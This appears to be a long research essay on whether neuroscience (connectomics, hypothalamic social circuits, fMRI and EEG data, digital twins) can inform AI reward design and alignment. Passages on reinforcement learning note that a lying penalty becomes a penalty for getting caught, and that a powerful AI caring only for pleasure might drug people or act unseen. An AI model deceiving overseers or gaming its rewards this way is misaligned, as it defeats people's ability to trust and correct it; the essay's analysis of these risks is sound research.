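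In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes assigns the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum to the learning part. He thinks they start life with more or less random connections, like an untrained artificial network. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the steering part. They contain circuits for particular jobs, such as making food pleasant to a hungry animal, and do some crude sensory processing of their own. The superior colliculus, for example, can detect faces and fast-moving objects without input from the visual cortex.

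The difficulty is to explain how such crude circuits can respond to learned ideas, such as "my boss" or "an unpaid debt". Byrnes's answer is that the learning part contains a large number of predictors, each of which learns to anticipate one signal from the steering part. Marblestone explained the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), with the example of flinching from a spider:

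- A small dark object skitters towards a child, and the child flinches by reflex.
- A predictor receives input from many neurons in the cortex. It strengthens its connections to those that were active just before the flinch, including some that represent spiders.
- Later, someone mentions a spider on the child's back. The same cortical neurons become active, the predictor responds, and the child flinches without having seen anything.

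The genome needs to specify only the reflex and the predictor, because the brain learns the link to the word. If social reactions work similarly, this would explain how a person can feel ashamed of an email.

The fourth step concerns AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that earn more reward. The reward function is usually a tiny part of the code, but Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that if developers reversed the rewards for winning and losing in the game-playing program AlphaZero, it would become very good at losing. More troublingly, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the program receives it only when somebody notices the lie. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that avoids this problem.

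Human brains provide one example of a reward function that leads to compassion, though not reliably. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, future programmers would have a "reward function slot" to fill, and Byrnes hopes that understanding the human reward function would help them fill it.

Byrnes favours connectomics because he expects it to reveal more about the brain's steering part than its learning part. A connectome lacks learning rules, so a map of the cortex would mostly show what one animal has learned. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, he expects hundreds of specialised circuits whose wiring shows fairly directly what they do. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he complains that almost all the neuroscientists with a talent for AI study the learning part, and care about the steering part only where it delivers rewards. He warns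 that if they succeed first, developers will have powerful learning algorithms and no idea how to make them compassionate.

### A proposed circuit for compassion and spite

Byrnes has also proposed how one social drive might work. Suppose Anna sees her friend Ben open a letter and smile. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to his face and voice, and switch on a signal indicating that she is thinking about another person. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns her attention away from her own bodily feelings. Her cortex is occupied with Ben, so any feeling it represents then is probably one she associates with him. A predictor that learned from Anna's own pleasure now responds to his. Because the other-person signal is on, the steering part treats the prediction as information about Ben, and Anna's brain generates a reward.

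If Anna regards Ben as an enemy, the sign flips and his pleasure becomes unpleasant to her. Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams, but a rough formula captures the main idea:

reward = a × f × p

Here p is the other person's apparent pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative), f runs from positive for friends to negative for enemies, and a is how much seems to be at stake. In schadenfreude, an enemy is in pain, so f and p are both negative and the product is positive.

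The same circuit could explain why people want to be liked. Eye contact strongly activates it, and someone who makes eye contact with Anna is usually thinking about her, so the circuit would reward her mainly for other people's pleasant thoughts about her.

Byrnes describes the general framework of innate detectors and predictors as "rock-solid in my mind" but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the other-person signal is, but his best guess is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus.

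Rodents show some relevant behaviour. In experiments Byrnes cites, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats, but only those they were friendly towards. Byrnes acknowledges that this doesn't require the circuit he proposes, since a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

### Social circuits in flies and mice

The male fly connectome shows how much social wiring a genome can specify. Berg and colleagues compared the male's brain with the earlier female map and used two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, to help identify neurons involved in sexual behaviour. About 5% of neurons in the male's central brain, and about 2% in the female's, belong to types that exist in only one sex or differ between the sexes. Most of these neurons are in higher brain centres, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely the same in both sexes. Males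 and females therefore receive similar information and have similar muscles, but the different wiring in between leads to different behaviour.

The male-specific neurons include a group called P1, which combines signals from the sight, smell and taste of other flies. When experimenters activate P1 neurons, a male begins to court, extending a wing and vibrating it to sing, even if no female is present. So an innate social circuit can occupy a small set of identifiable cells, and researchers can use a connectome to trace their inputs. But Byrnes's argument depends on innate signals that train a learner, and triggering a song is closer to a reflex.

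The fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning, is a better match. Marblestone's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, notes that about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different compartments there. He takes this as a sign that brains have long used many specialised teaching signals rather than a single reward. But most of what researchers know about these signals concerns food and punishment, and none of it shows that flies care how other flies feel.

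In mice, the strongest evidence comes from experiments that switch hypothalamic neurons on and off. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported that a set of neurons in the medial preoptic area that produce the neuropeptide galanin became active when mice cared for pups. Killing these neurons severely impaired parental care in both sexes. Virgin males normally attack pups, but when the neurons were activated with light, the males attacked less and began to groom the pups.

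David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found something similar for aggression in 2011. Stimulating part of the ventromedial hypothalamus made male mice attack females and inanimate objects, and silencing it reduced fights between males. Many neurons that were active during attacks were suppressed during mating, so the two behaviours appear to compete within the same small area.

A more recent study from Dulac's laboratory, which Asterisk also cites, describes something closer to a drive in Byrnes's sense. Mice that have spent time alone seek out company and interact more when they get it, much as a hungry animal eats more. The researchers found one group of preoptic neurons that became active during isolation and another that became active on reunion. Manipulating these neurons changed the animals' sociability. Touch was necessary, since mice that could see, hear and smell others but not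 touch them remained socially deprived.

These experiments place social functions in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes would look for them. But a mouse that seeks contact may want warmth and touch without caring about its companion's welfare, and a mouse that grooms a pup may have no sense of what the pup feels. The studies are much stronger evidence that the hypothalamus drives social behaviour than that it produces compassion.

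### Inferring a reward function

It is hard to work out an animal's rewards from its behaviour alone, because many different reward functions would usually make sense of the same choices. For example, a person who returns a lost wallet may be moved by the owner's relief or by the prospect of thanks. The two motives predict different behaviour only in unusual cases, such as when nobody will ever know who returned the wallet, and those cases matter most with a powerful AI.

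Neural recordings can narrow down what a brain is using as a reward, and the clearest example is in songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without revising it. Behaviour alone would show only that the song improves, while the recordings show what the bird's brain is using as a reward and when it stops using it.

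This reward depends on a song the bird has learned, so it also shows that an innate drive can use learned information, as Byrnes's theory requires. But researchers could measure each error because they knew in advance what a correct note sounded like, and nobody has a comparable measure of kindness.

### Is the division into two parts real?

The cell-type atlases are the main anatomical evidence. Marblestone argued to Patel that a circuit that works without learning needs neurons that use surface molecules to recognise their correct partners during development, so more innate wiring should mean more cell types. A learning network can instead repeat a few types many times and adjust the connections through experience.

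The theory therefore predicts the concentration of cell types below the cortex, but so do other theories. The hypothalamus and brainstem regulate breathing, blood pressure, body temperature and hormone release. Each of these functions could need its own cell types without contributing to reward. The atlases count cell types but contain little information about what most of them do.

The cortex isn't uniform either. *Spatial transcriptomics in neuroscience* describes a comparison in which one type of neuron made up a third of the excitatory cells in mouse visual cortex but was absent from prefrontal cortex. A defender of the theory can treat this as a difference in settings, like the number of layers in an artificial network. The steering part also learns to some extent. Anderson's laboratory found in 2017 that neurons in the aggression area of socially inexperienced male mice responded similarly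 to males and females, and responded differently only after the mice gained social experience. Byrnes could reply that the learning takes place in predictors elsewhere that feed into the hypothalamus, but the recordings don't show where the change occurs.

Byrnes accepts that many neuroscientists dispute the more basic claim that the brain does reinforcement learning, though he thinks much of the disagreement is over how broadly to define the term. Some kindness may also come from imitation and culture without any dedicated social reward. Byrnes thinks people imitate those they admire because innate drives make admiration matter to them. That is plausible, but the same explanation could fit any example of cultural learning, so his theory needs a more specific test.

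### From mice to human morality

Even if the division holds, human compassion may depend on circuits that mice lack. Byrnes himself worries that the innate drives behind human social life may differ in important ways from those of chimpanzees, let alone rodents. Primate data are limited. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* sampled only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem, because these regions contain many rare cell types in small areas.

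Marblestone and Payne propose a $150 million programme to compare species by mapping five brains in five years: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are strongly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies with a breeding queen. A circuit found in all five brains would probably be part of the basic circuitry of social mammals, while one found only in the vole might explain its pair bonds.

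Five brains are a small sample. With one vole, researchers can't tell a species difference from an individual one, and voles differ from mole-rats in many ways besides their social lives. The maps would be more useful for choosing which neurons to test than for identifying the cause of a behaviour. Marblestone also told Patel that he would like to map a human steering system. That would avoid the problem of translating between species, but most of the follow-up experiments couldn't be done on people.

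In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes would copy only some human drives. He would keep the rewards people get from others' pleasure and approval, and leave out spite and the urge to provoke enemies. He sees problems even with the drives he would keep. An AI that cared only about human pleasure might strap everyone to a table and drug them into bliss. A desire for approval could counter this by making the AI value honesty and respect people's wishes. But in people that desire may depend on some chance of getting caught, and a far more powerful AI might face no such risk. An AI could also extend its sympathy to the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or withhold it from some people, as humans do. Brain data could show how the human mechanism works, but these failures come from putting that mechanism in a very different situation.

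### Whether AI will resemble a brain

Today's most capable AI systems are language models, which are first trained to predict text. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if such models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's account has little to contribute to AI safety. Byrnes is betting that they aren't, and that developers will return to systems that learn continuously through reinforcement, as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton also expect. That bet looks riskier now than when he set it out in 2023, because language models have improved a great deal since then.

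A reader's comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that reward design matters for language models too. Developers already use reinforcement learning to shape these models after the initial training, and some of the reward comes from another model that judges answers against written principles. This is a fair point, but it supports research on reward functions in general, rather than on the brain's in particular. A language model has already learned concepts of honesty and suffering from human text, so developers can refer to them in plain words and mostly don't need the brain's method of attaching crude signals to unlabelled concepts.

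The research may also take too long. Marblestone told Patel that it is "not super practical and relevant" if AI transforms the world within a few years. His own estimate was around ten years. On that estimate, a five-year mapping programme that began in 2027 would finish in 2032, leaving about three years to turn wiring diagrams into a usable reward function. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes reported diminishing returns from puzzling over neuroscience and turned to the design of AI motivations. He still calls for connectomic data, because he has developed his hypotheses about as far as the existing literature allows.

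### Safety gains and capability gains

Byrnes argues that connectomics would help safety more than capability, since a map of the cortex would reveal little about how it learns. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes most work on copying brains because it could speed up AI, but says, citing Byrnes, that connectomics may be an exception.

Marblestone's case for the same maps undermines this reassurance. He suspects people learn from far less data than AI models because evolution gave them many specialised training signals, which direct a baby's attention to faces, voices and eye contact. If he is right, the steering circuits help explain efficient learning as well as kindness, and a company could use what they reveal about learning without making its AI kind. He also hopes connectomes will help determine which learning rule the cortex uses, the discovery Byrnes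 wants to delay.

Both views could be partly right. Signals that generate sympathy may add little to an AI's abilities, while signals that guide early learning may add a lot. But a whole-brain map would contain both kinds, and its makers plan to publish it openly. A project that mapped only the hypothalamus and its social circuits would fit Byrnes's argument better than mapping complete brains, as Marblestone and Payne propose.

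### Measurements that would test the hypothesis

Comparing the wiring of genetically identical mice raised in different conditions would test Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. If he is right, connections between cell types should vary much less from mouse to mouse in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex. Similar variation in both would be evidence against the division. The comparison has to use cell types because individual synapses differ even between genetically identical worms.

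For the social part of the theory, Byrnes suggests starting with an innate detector, such as one for faces, and tracing its outputs. Each group of cells it reaches is a candidate for the other-person signal. The strongest candidates would also receive input from learned predictors and send output towards dopamine neurons. A connectome with labelled cell types could show all these connections at once.

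Experimenters could then silence the candidate neurons while a rat learns to free a trapped companion. If the hypothesis is right, the rat would still learn to press a lever for food but would no longer learn to help. If it learned to help as quickly as before, those neurons would not be the source of the reward. To rule out a simple liking for happy squeaks, the experimenters could replace the companion's sounds and smells with a tone that the rat has learned to associate with its release. Neurons that respond to the tone must be receiving learned information.

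The most distinctive prediction is that a predictor trained on an animal's own feelings also responds to another's. A 2019 study by Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues in Amsterdam partly supports this. It reported neurons in the rat's cingulate cortex that responded both when a rat was in pain and when it saw another rat receive a shock. Temporarily inactivating the area made rats freeze less in response to another rat's distress. Byrnes had guessed that this kind of predictor would be in the cingulate or the nearby prefrontal cortex. The recordings don't show whether the signal reaches the hypothalamus, or whether a rat treats another's relief as a reward worth working for.

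## Scans and scalp recordings of people

Moral judgements, such as whether a lie was kind, can only be studied in people. Rats can learn to free a trapped companion, but they can't make judgements like these. Researchers mostly study people's brains with scanners and sensors that work from outside the head.

### What each method detects

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the voltages that neurons near the brain's surface produce when many of them are active together. Each electrode records the summed signal of millions of neurons, blurred by the skull. EEG tracks the timing of activity very well, with 250 to 1,000 or more readings a second, but a blink can produce a signal 10 to 100 times larger than the brain's. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields produced by the electrical currents in the same neurons. Bone hardly distorts these fields,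 so MEG locates activity more precisely than EEG, but the fields are so weak that the equipment needs a magnetically shielded room.

Other methods track changes in the brain's blood supply. Active neurons use oxygen, and within seconds the body sends them more oxygen-rich blood than they need. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can detect this change throughout the brain because blood with and without oxygen behaves differently in a magnetic field. Zanichelli and colleagues note that more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image, because the signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall.

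Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp and measures how much the blood absorbs. It is as slow as other blood-based methods and reaches only the outer cortex. But it tolerates movement much better than EEG, according to the review *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, so it suits studies of people who are moving.

Functional ultrasound sends sound pulses into the brain and records the echoes from moving red blood cells. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts its resolution at about 0.1 millimetres, much finer than that of ordinary fMRI. But an adult's skull absorbs most of the sound, so surgeons usually have to replace a piece of bone with a material that lets sound through.

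| Method | Detects | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | 1 cm or more | About 1 millisecond | Blinks and muscles swamp the signal |
| MEG | Magnetic fields | About 5 mm | About 1 millisecond | Shielded room |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | 1 to 3 mm | Several seconds | Lying still in a scanner |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen | 1 to 3 cm | Several seconds | Outer cortex only |
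| Functional ultrasound | Blood volume | About 0.1 mm | 1 to 2 seconds | Window in the skull |

### What a voxel can show

An fMRI scan gives one number for each voxel, a small block of brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a voxel of one cubic millimetre averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Most studies use larger voxels. A common size is a cube 2.6 millimetres on each side, which has a volume of 17.6 cubic millimetres and contains several hundred thousand neurons or more. This is roughly why Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* puts the number at "a million or so".

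A circuit depends on which neurons excite or inhibit which others, and an fMRI voxel doesn't show this because it averages over many neurons. Inhibitory neurons use energy too, so a voxel can brighten because its cells are processing something or because other cells are inhibiting them. The signal's timing doesn't reveal these connections either, because one neuron influences another within milliseconds and the blood responds over seconds.

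Patterns across many voxels are more informative. In 2005, two research groups used activity in a person's visual cortex to decode the tilt of the stripes the person was viewing, although every voxel there contains neurons that respond to all the different orientations. Each voxel responded slightly more to some tilts than to others, and a decoder combined these small biases. Researchers still disagree about where the biases come from, but the result shows that fMRI can locate a representation without revealing the circuit that produces it.

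Researchers can also use this data to compare how a brain and an AI model represent the same things, without matching individual neurons to units in the model. Suppose a person and a model are shown the same 100 pictures. For every pair of pictures, researchers measure how much the activity differs between the two pictures, in the brain and in the model. This gives two lists of 4,950 differences, one for the brain and one for the model. If the lists are similar, the brain and the model group the pictures in similar ways.

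MindBlog's *Strengths and Limits of fMRI studies on the brain* (2008) quotes the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis as writing that fMRI "is not and will never be a mind reader", but also that it isn't worthless.

### Many people briefly, or a few for a long time

In the largest datasets, each person was scanned once or twice. The Human Connectome Project, which despite its name did not map synapses, scanned about 1,100 young adults for roughly two hours each. In its social task, which lasts about seven minutes, people watch clips of shapes that either drift at random or seem to chase and tease one another, then say whether the shapes were interacting. Other tasks involve gambling, abstract matching, emotional faces, and questions about short fables, but none requires a moral judgment.

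UK Biobank, a British health study, scanned its 100,000th volunteer in July 2025. Each volunteer spends about six minutes at rest in the fMRI scanner and four minutes matching faces and shapes. These scans are very useful for studying disease, but researchers can learn little from them about how people reason.

Datasets this large can show whether brains differ between more and less aggressive people, for example, although the differences are usually tiny. In 2022, Scott Marek and colleagues analysed scans of about 50,000 people and found that the typical correlation between a brain measure and a psychological trait was around 0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

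Other projects scan a few people for tens of hours each, so researchers can model each brain separately. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions in a powerful scanner. They judged only whether they had seen each photograph before. The dataset is excellent for research on vision but contains almost nothing about people's values.

Courtois NeuroMod, a Canadian project with six participants, is broader. The participants watched about 50 hours of the sitcom *Friends*, played video games, and repeated the Human Connectome Project's tasks around 15 times, which adds up to about an hour and three quarters of the social task per person. A French project, Individual Brain Charting, has had about a dozen people do dozens of tasks, including stories about false beliefs.

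The best-known open data on moral judgement come from Rebecca Saxe's laboratory at MIT. A few dozen people were scanned while they read short stories about harmful or disgusting acts and judged how wrong the acts were. The dataset is small for training an AI model, and the one attempt that Mineault and colleagues cite showed no benefit.

They would like new datasets with at least ten hours per person, recorded during games that involve ethics and cooperation, such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and often betray one another. No existing dataset has that much recording per person of this kind of activity. *Friends* shows many social situations, but viewers make no decisions, so researchers would have to guess what they thought of each character's behaviour.

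### How much information a brain recording carries

Mineault and colleagues tried to put brain data and behaviour on a common scale, bits per second. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

| Source | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | Talking | 39 |
| Behaviour in general | Various | 10 |
| Implanted electrodes | Producing speech | 8.69 and 13.33 |
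| fMRI | Identifying a story the person hears | 6.95 |
| fMRI | Identifying a picture the person sees | 3.24 |
| EEG | Spelling | 1.31 |
| EEG with flickering targets | Spelling | 16.86 |
| Functional ultrasound | Planning a movement | 0.087 |
| fNIRS | Telling three mental states apart | 0.078 |

They conclude that implants can match the 10 bits per second of behaviour and that fMRI comes within a factor of two of that rate. The figures in the table are less comparable than they look because the studies measured different things.

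For speech from implants, the published figures fit a simple formula: words per second, times the share of words that are correct, times the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. In the 2023 study behind the highest figure, a woman with paralysis produced 62 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, and 23.8% of the words were wrong. This gives

(62 ÷ 60) × 0.762 × log₂(125,000) ≈ 13.3 bits per second.

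The 8.69 figure matches a later implant that produced about 32 words a minute, with 2.5% of them wrong. Most users would prefer this implant, but it scores lower because it is slower.

The formula treats all 125,000 words as equally likely, so each correct word counts as about 17 bits. Words in real sentences are much easier to guess. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimated behaviour at 10 bits per second, credited a skilled typist with only about one bit per letter, or five per word. By that standard, the 2023 implant would score about 4 bits per second, well below their estimate for behaviour. Much of the apparent match between implants and behaviour therefore comes from assigning different numbers of bits to each word.

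Vocabulary size also affects how much information each decoded word conveys. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) cites a system for electrodes on the brain's surface that has a vocabulary of 1,024 words and gets roughly 25% of words wrong. Its error rate is almost the same as in the 2023 study, but each spoken word conveys 7.5 bits instead of 12.9 because there are fewer words to choose from.

The fMRI figure for stories comes from a different kind of calculation. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, used about 20 hours of scans from each of three people listening to podcasts. They trained a model to predict each person's brain activity from the words. For every two-second scan of a new story, they then ranked the real passage against more than 140,000 others by how well it explained the activity. If the real passage came ninth, the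 scan provided

log₂(140,000 ÷ 9) ≈ 13.9 bits.

That is the average they estimate for the participant whose brain was easiest to decode, and dividing it by two seconds gives 6.95.

This estimate is probably too high. The real passage was always among the candidates, whereas a decoder normally has to find the words itself. The blood signal also spreads over about ten seconds, so successive scans partly reflect the same words, and adding up their bits counts some information more than once. When the team's best decoder had to write text, it often captured only the gist. It also needed about 500 hours on a high-end AI chip to decode a 15-minute scan.

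Better algorithms could extract more information from the same scanner. Antonello and colleagues estimate that an ideal model of the brain's responses would add at least 2.7 bits per scan, and that a better model of the noise would add at least 1.2 bits. If the two gains added together, the rate would reach 8.9 bits per second.

The high EEG figure is a special case. The user looks at one of many flickering targets on a screen, and activity in the visual cortex follows the flicker. An eye tracker could identify the target without measuring the brain. The low ultrasound figure may understate what the method can do, since it is based on a small part of the brain. It also came from monkeys, and Zhang reports that all the evidence for decoding intended movements with ultrasound still comes from animals.

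### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Progress since the roadmap has been uneven. In 2025, Meta's Brain2Qwerty study recorded brain signals from 35 volunteers while they typed sentences they had just memorised, and reconstructed the sentences from those signals. The decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average with MEG (19% for the best participants) and 67% with EEG. The MEG result is impressive for a method that needs no surgery, but the decoder had help from a language model and reconstructed text that was already available from the keyboard.

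The same year, the American company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from electrodes in sheep listening to tones. The figure measures how well the device picks up sounds the experimenters chose, so it can't be compared with the rate at which a person expresses thoughts.

*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, still considers fMRI too slow for live communication, though valuable for mapping meaning across the brain. It says that claims of turning EEG into unrestricted text are disputed. Some systems received the correct previous words during testing, so a language model could predict the next word with little information from the EEG. In 2024, Hyejeong Jo and colleagues found that several such models performed about as well on random noise as on EEG. MEG researchers are gathering more data per person, as fMRI researchers did. LibriBrain, released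 in 2025, contains over 50 hours of MEG from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories.

### When brain data would be worth collecting

Mineault and colleagues conclude from their comparison that nobody should pay for a large collection of brain data to train AI unless the data reveal something that behaviour can't, or cost less per bit than behavioural data.

Cost is the harder test to pass because fMRI and EEG both cost far more per bit than typing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fMRI costs about $1,000 an hour. At 6.95 bits per second, an hour yields about 25,000 bits, or 4 cents a bit. EEG costs $50 to $200 an hour, or 1 to 4 cents a bit at the spelling rate. A typist producing 10 bits per second for $15 an hour costs about 0.04 cents a bit, roughly a hundredth of the cost of fMRI.

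AI developers often collect far less information from people than a typist could provide, though. A rater who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down every 30 seconds provides at most 120 bits an hour, which costs 12.5 cents a bit at the same wage. Bits from fMRI seem cheap by comparison, but they identify which story a person heard, which the experimenter already knew. To improve on ratings, a scan would have to provide bits about the person's judgement, and nobody has measured how many it contains. Asking raters to explain their answers would also be much cheaper than scanning them.

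That leaves information people can't or won't express. Mineault and colleagues suggest intuitions about social situations, the steps of a difficult decision, and hidden states such as malice or insincere agreement. There is some evidence that brains contain useful information of this kind. In 2017, Alexander Genevsky, Brian Knutson and Carolyn Yoon scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward, helped forecast which projects later reached their targets online, while the participants' own choices did not.

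The study shows that a brain signal can generalise to other people better than stated choices do. But the signal forecast what was popular, which is different from what people would endorse on reflection. A system that learned from reward signals like this one might become good at tempting people.

### Reading intentions and lies

Intentions are among the hidden states a safety researcher would want to detect, and experiments have decoded them with modest success. In 2007, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked eight volunteers to decide secretly whether to add or subtract two numbers that would appear a few seconds later. A decoder using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, identified the choice 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody can yet scan a person and list what they intend to do. In this experiment, the volunteers were cooperating and the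 decoder had only two options to choose from.

In 2013, Jorie Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues reported that activity patterns in the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in understanding other minds, differed between stories of deliberate and accidental harm. People whose patterns differed more also gave more weight to intent when judging the act. Few other findings link a brain scan to the reasoning behind a moral judgement, although the correlation doesn't prove that the region produces the judgement.

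Lie detection is probably less accurate outside the laboratory than in it. In a 2005 study by Andrew Kozel and colleagues, each participant took either a watch or a ring and then denied taking both. Software correctly identified which denial was the lie for 28 of 31 people. The test was unusually easy because the software only had to choose between two denials, exactly one of which was a lie.

The group later ran a test closer to a real investigation, in which some participants had carried out a mock crime and others had not. The software correctly flagged all nine guilty participants as lying, but it also wrongly flagged 10 of the 15 innocent ones (67%).

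People can also deliberately make fMRI lie detection less accurate. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues tested whether fMRI could detect people who were concealing their date of birth. It was right every time until the participants learned to move a finger or toe imperceptibly when they saw certain other dates, which reduced accuracy to 33%.

When few people are lying, even a fairly accurate test can flag more honest people than liars. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, 50 of them are lying, and the test is wrong 10% of the time for both liars and honest people. It would flag 45 liars and 95 honest people, so only about a third of those flagged would be lying. With the error rates from the mock-crime study, it would flag all 50 liars and about 630 honest people.

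In 2010, Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of health-care fraud, offered an American court brain scans as proof of his honesty. He had failed one of two lie-detection tests in the scanner. The company that ran them blamed tiredness and repeated the failed test, which he then passed. The court excluded the scans, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2012.

A laboratory using scans to test whether AI raters sincerely believed their answers would face the same problems. Lying and answering a hard question honestly both take effort and attention, so a decoder trained on simple lies may detect only the effort.

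### Consent and privacy

Human brain data are harder to share than recordings from mice because they can identify the person scanned. An ordinary MRI scan includes the shape of the face. In 2019, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues used face-recognition software to match scans of 84 volunteers to photographs, and the software ranked the correct photograph first for 70 of them (83%). Archives now usually ask researchers to remove the face before sharing a scan. Brain activity can also identify people. In 2015, Emily Finn and colleagues matched two scans of the same person among 126 people with over 90% accuracy, using only how activity in different regions rose and fell together. This is a smaller risk than a recognisable face because it requires another scan of the same person.

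Archives balance access against privacy in different ways. OpenNeuro releases most of its data to anyone. UK Biobank gives access only to approved researchers, who must agree not to pass the data on. The Human Connectome Project shares most of its scans freely but restricts details that could help to identify people, such as family relationships. The recordings that matter most for safety research can be the most tightly restricted. Many volunteers would let strangers see how they responded to a photograph of a zebra but would object if the data revealed their views on abortion.

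So far, people have kept considerable control over what decoders can learn. Antonello and colleagues note that decoders of the stories people hear have needed the participant's cooperation, and that participants could defeat them by thinking about something else. They nevertheless call for privacy rules before the methods improve. One safeguard weakened in 2025, when Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth showed that a decoder trained on some people could adapt to a new person with about an hour of scans, taken while that person simply watched silent films.

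Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and UNESCO adopted recommendations on neurotechnology in 2025. The state laws mainly cover companies and their customers, so the use of academic datasets still depends largely on the consent forms that participants signed. Someone who agreed in 2012 to share a scan for brain research probably didn't consider that a company might train an AI model on it. If that person objects, an archive can delete the scan, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

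## Models fitted to recordings and wiring

A recording shows how neurons responded to the stimuli an experimenter presented, and a connectome shows which neurons connect. To predict what a brain would do in new circumstances, researchers have to build a model. Some train an artificial neural network to reproduce recorded activity, without requiring its parts to correspond to real neurons. Others start with a connectome and estimate the properties that microscope images don't show.

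### How a digital twin works

Most digital twins model part of an animal's visual system. The usual design has a shared core and a separate readout for each neuron. The core is a network that turns an image or video into features, such as edges, textures and movements. A readout is a list of weights that determine how strongly each feature raises or lowers one neuron's predicted activity.

To train the twin, researchers record an animal's neurons while it watches images or videos, then feed the same material to the model. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the recordings. A common choice is

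loss = r − y × ln(r),

where y is the recorded response and r is the predicted one. If the recorded response is 4, predicting 1 gives a loss of 1, predicting 8 gives about −0.3, and predicting 4 gives about −1.5, the lowest possible value. Training adjusts the core and all the readouts together to reduce the total loss.

Because neural recordings are noisy, researchers score a twin only on the part of the response that repeats from trial to trial. The fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE) is

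FEVE = 1 − (prediction error − noise) ÷ (total variance − noise).

Suppose a neuron's responses have a variance of 10, of which 4 is noise, and the model's mean squared error is 5.5. Subtracting the noise from both leaves 6 of explainable variance and 1.5 of error, so the FEVE is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 6, or 75%. A model that predicted everything except the noise would score 100%.

### How much recording a twin needs

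In 2006, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that neuroscientists still didn't know what 85% of the primary visual cortex (V1) was doing, although it is one of the best-studied parts of the brain. To find out whether digital twins could close that gap, Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies of mice and macaques. In each brain area, accuracy rose with recording time t along an S-shaped curve:

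FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The slope a determines how quickly accuracy improves, and c shifts the curve left or right. When extended, the curves reach a FEVE of 80% at about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, a later visual area that responds to more complex shapes.

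An electrode session lasts three or four hours at most, so the V4 figure would require implanted probes or several days of imaging. The projections are also a best case, because the test images resembled the training images and nearly all the studies used still pictures. Mineault and colleagues also had to combine scores that laboratories had calculated differently.

A long recording of one neuron can't make up for a poor core. Some V1 neurons respond to an edge anywhere within a small area. If the core outputs only the brightness of each pixel, no set of readout weights can reproduce that response. In simulations, Mineault and colleagues found that a flawed core limits accuracy and makes the readout slower to learn. If the core limits FEVE to 60% and the readout has reached 90% of that limit, the FEVE is 54%.

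They then used a study of mouse V1 by Konstantin-Klemens Lurz and colleagues to estimate separate slopes for the readout and the core. The readout had a slope of 1.13, and the core's ceiling followed its own sigmoid with a slope of 0.15.

What these slopes imply depends on the base of the logarithm. Mineault and colleagues don't specify it, but their mathematical derivation works only with natural logarithms. For a simple regression with N observations, M weights and noise variance s², they show that

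FEVE ≈ N ÷ (N + M s²) = σ(ln N − ln(M s²)).

This curve has a slope of exactly 1, close to the 1.13 measured for the readout, so the logarithms are probably natural. The sigmoid equals 50% when its input is 0 and 80% when its input is ln 4, or about 1.39. Going from 50% to 80% therefore requires multiplying the data by e^(1.39 ÷ a).

| Part of the twin | Slope | Data needed to go from 50% to 80% |
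|---|---|---|
| Readout for one neuron | 1.13 | 3.4 times as much |
| Shared core | 0.15 | About 10,000 times as much |

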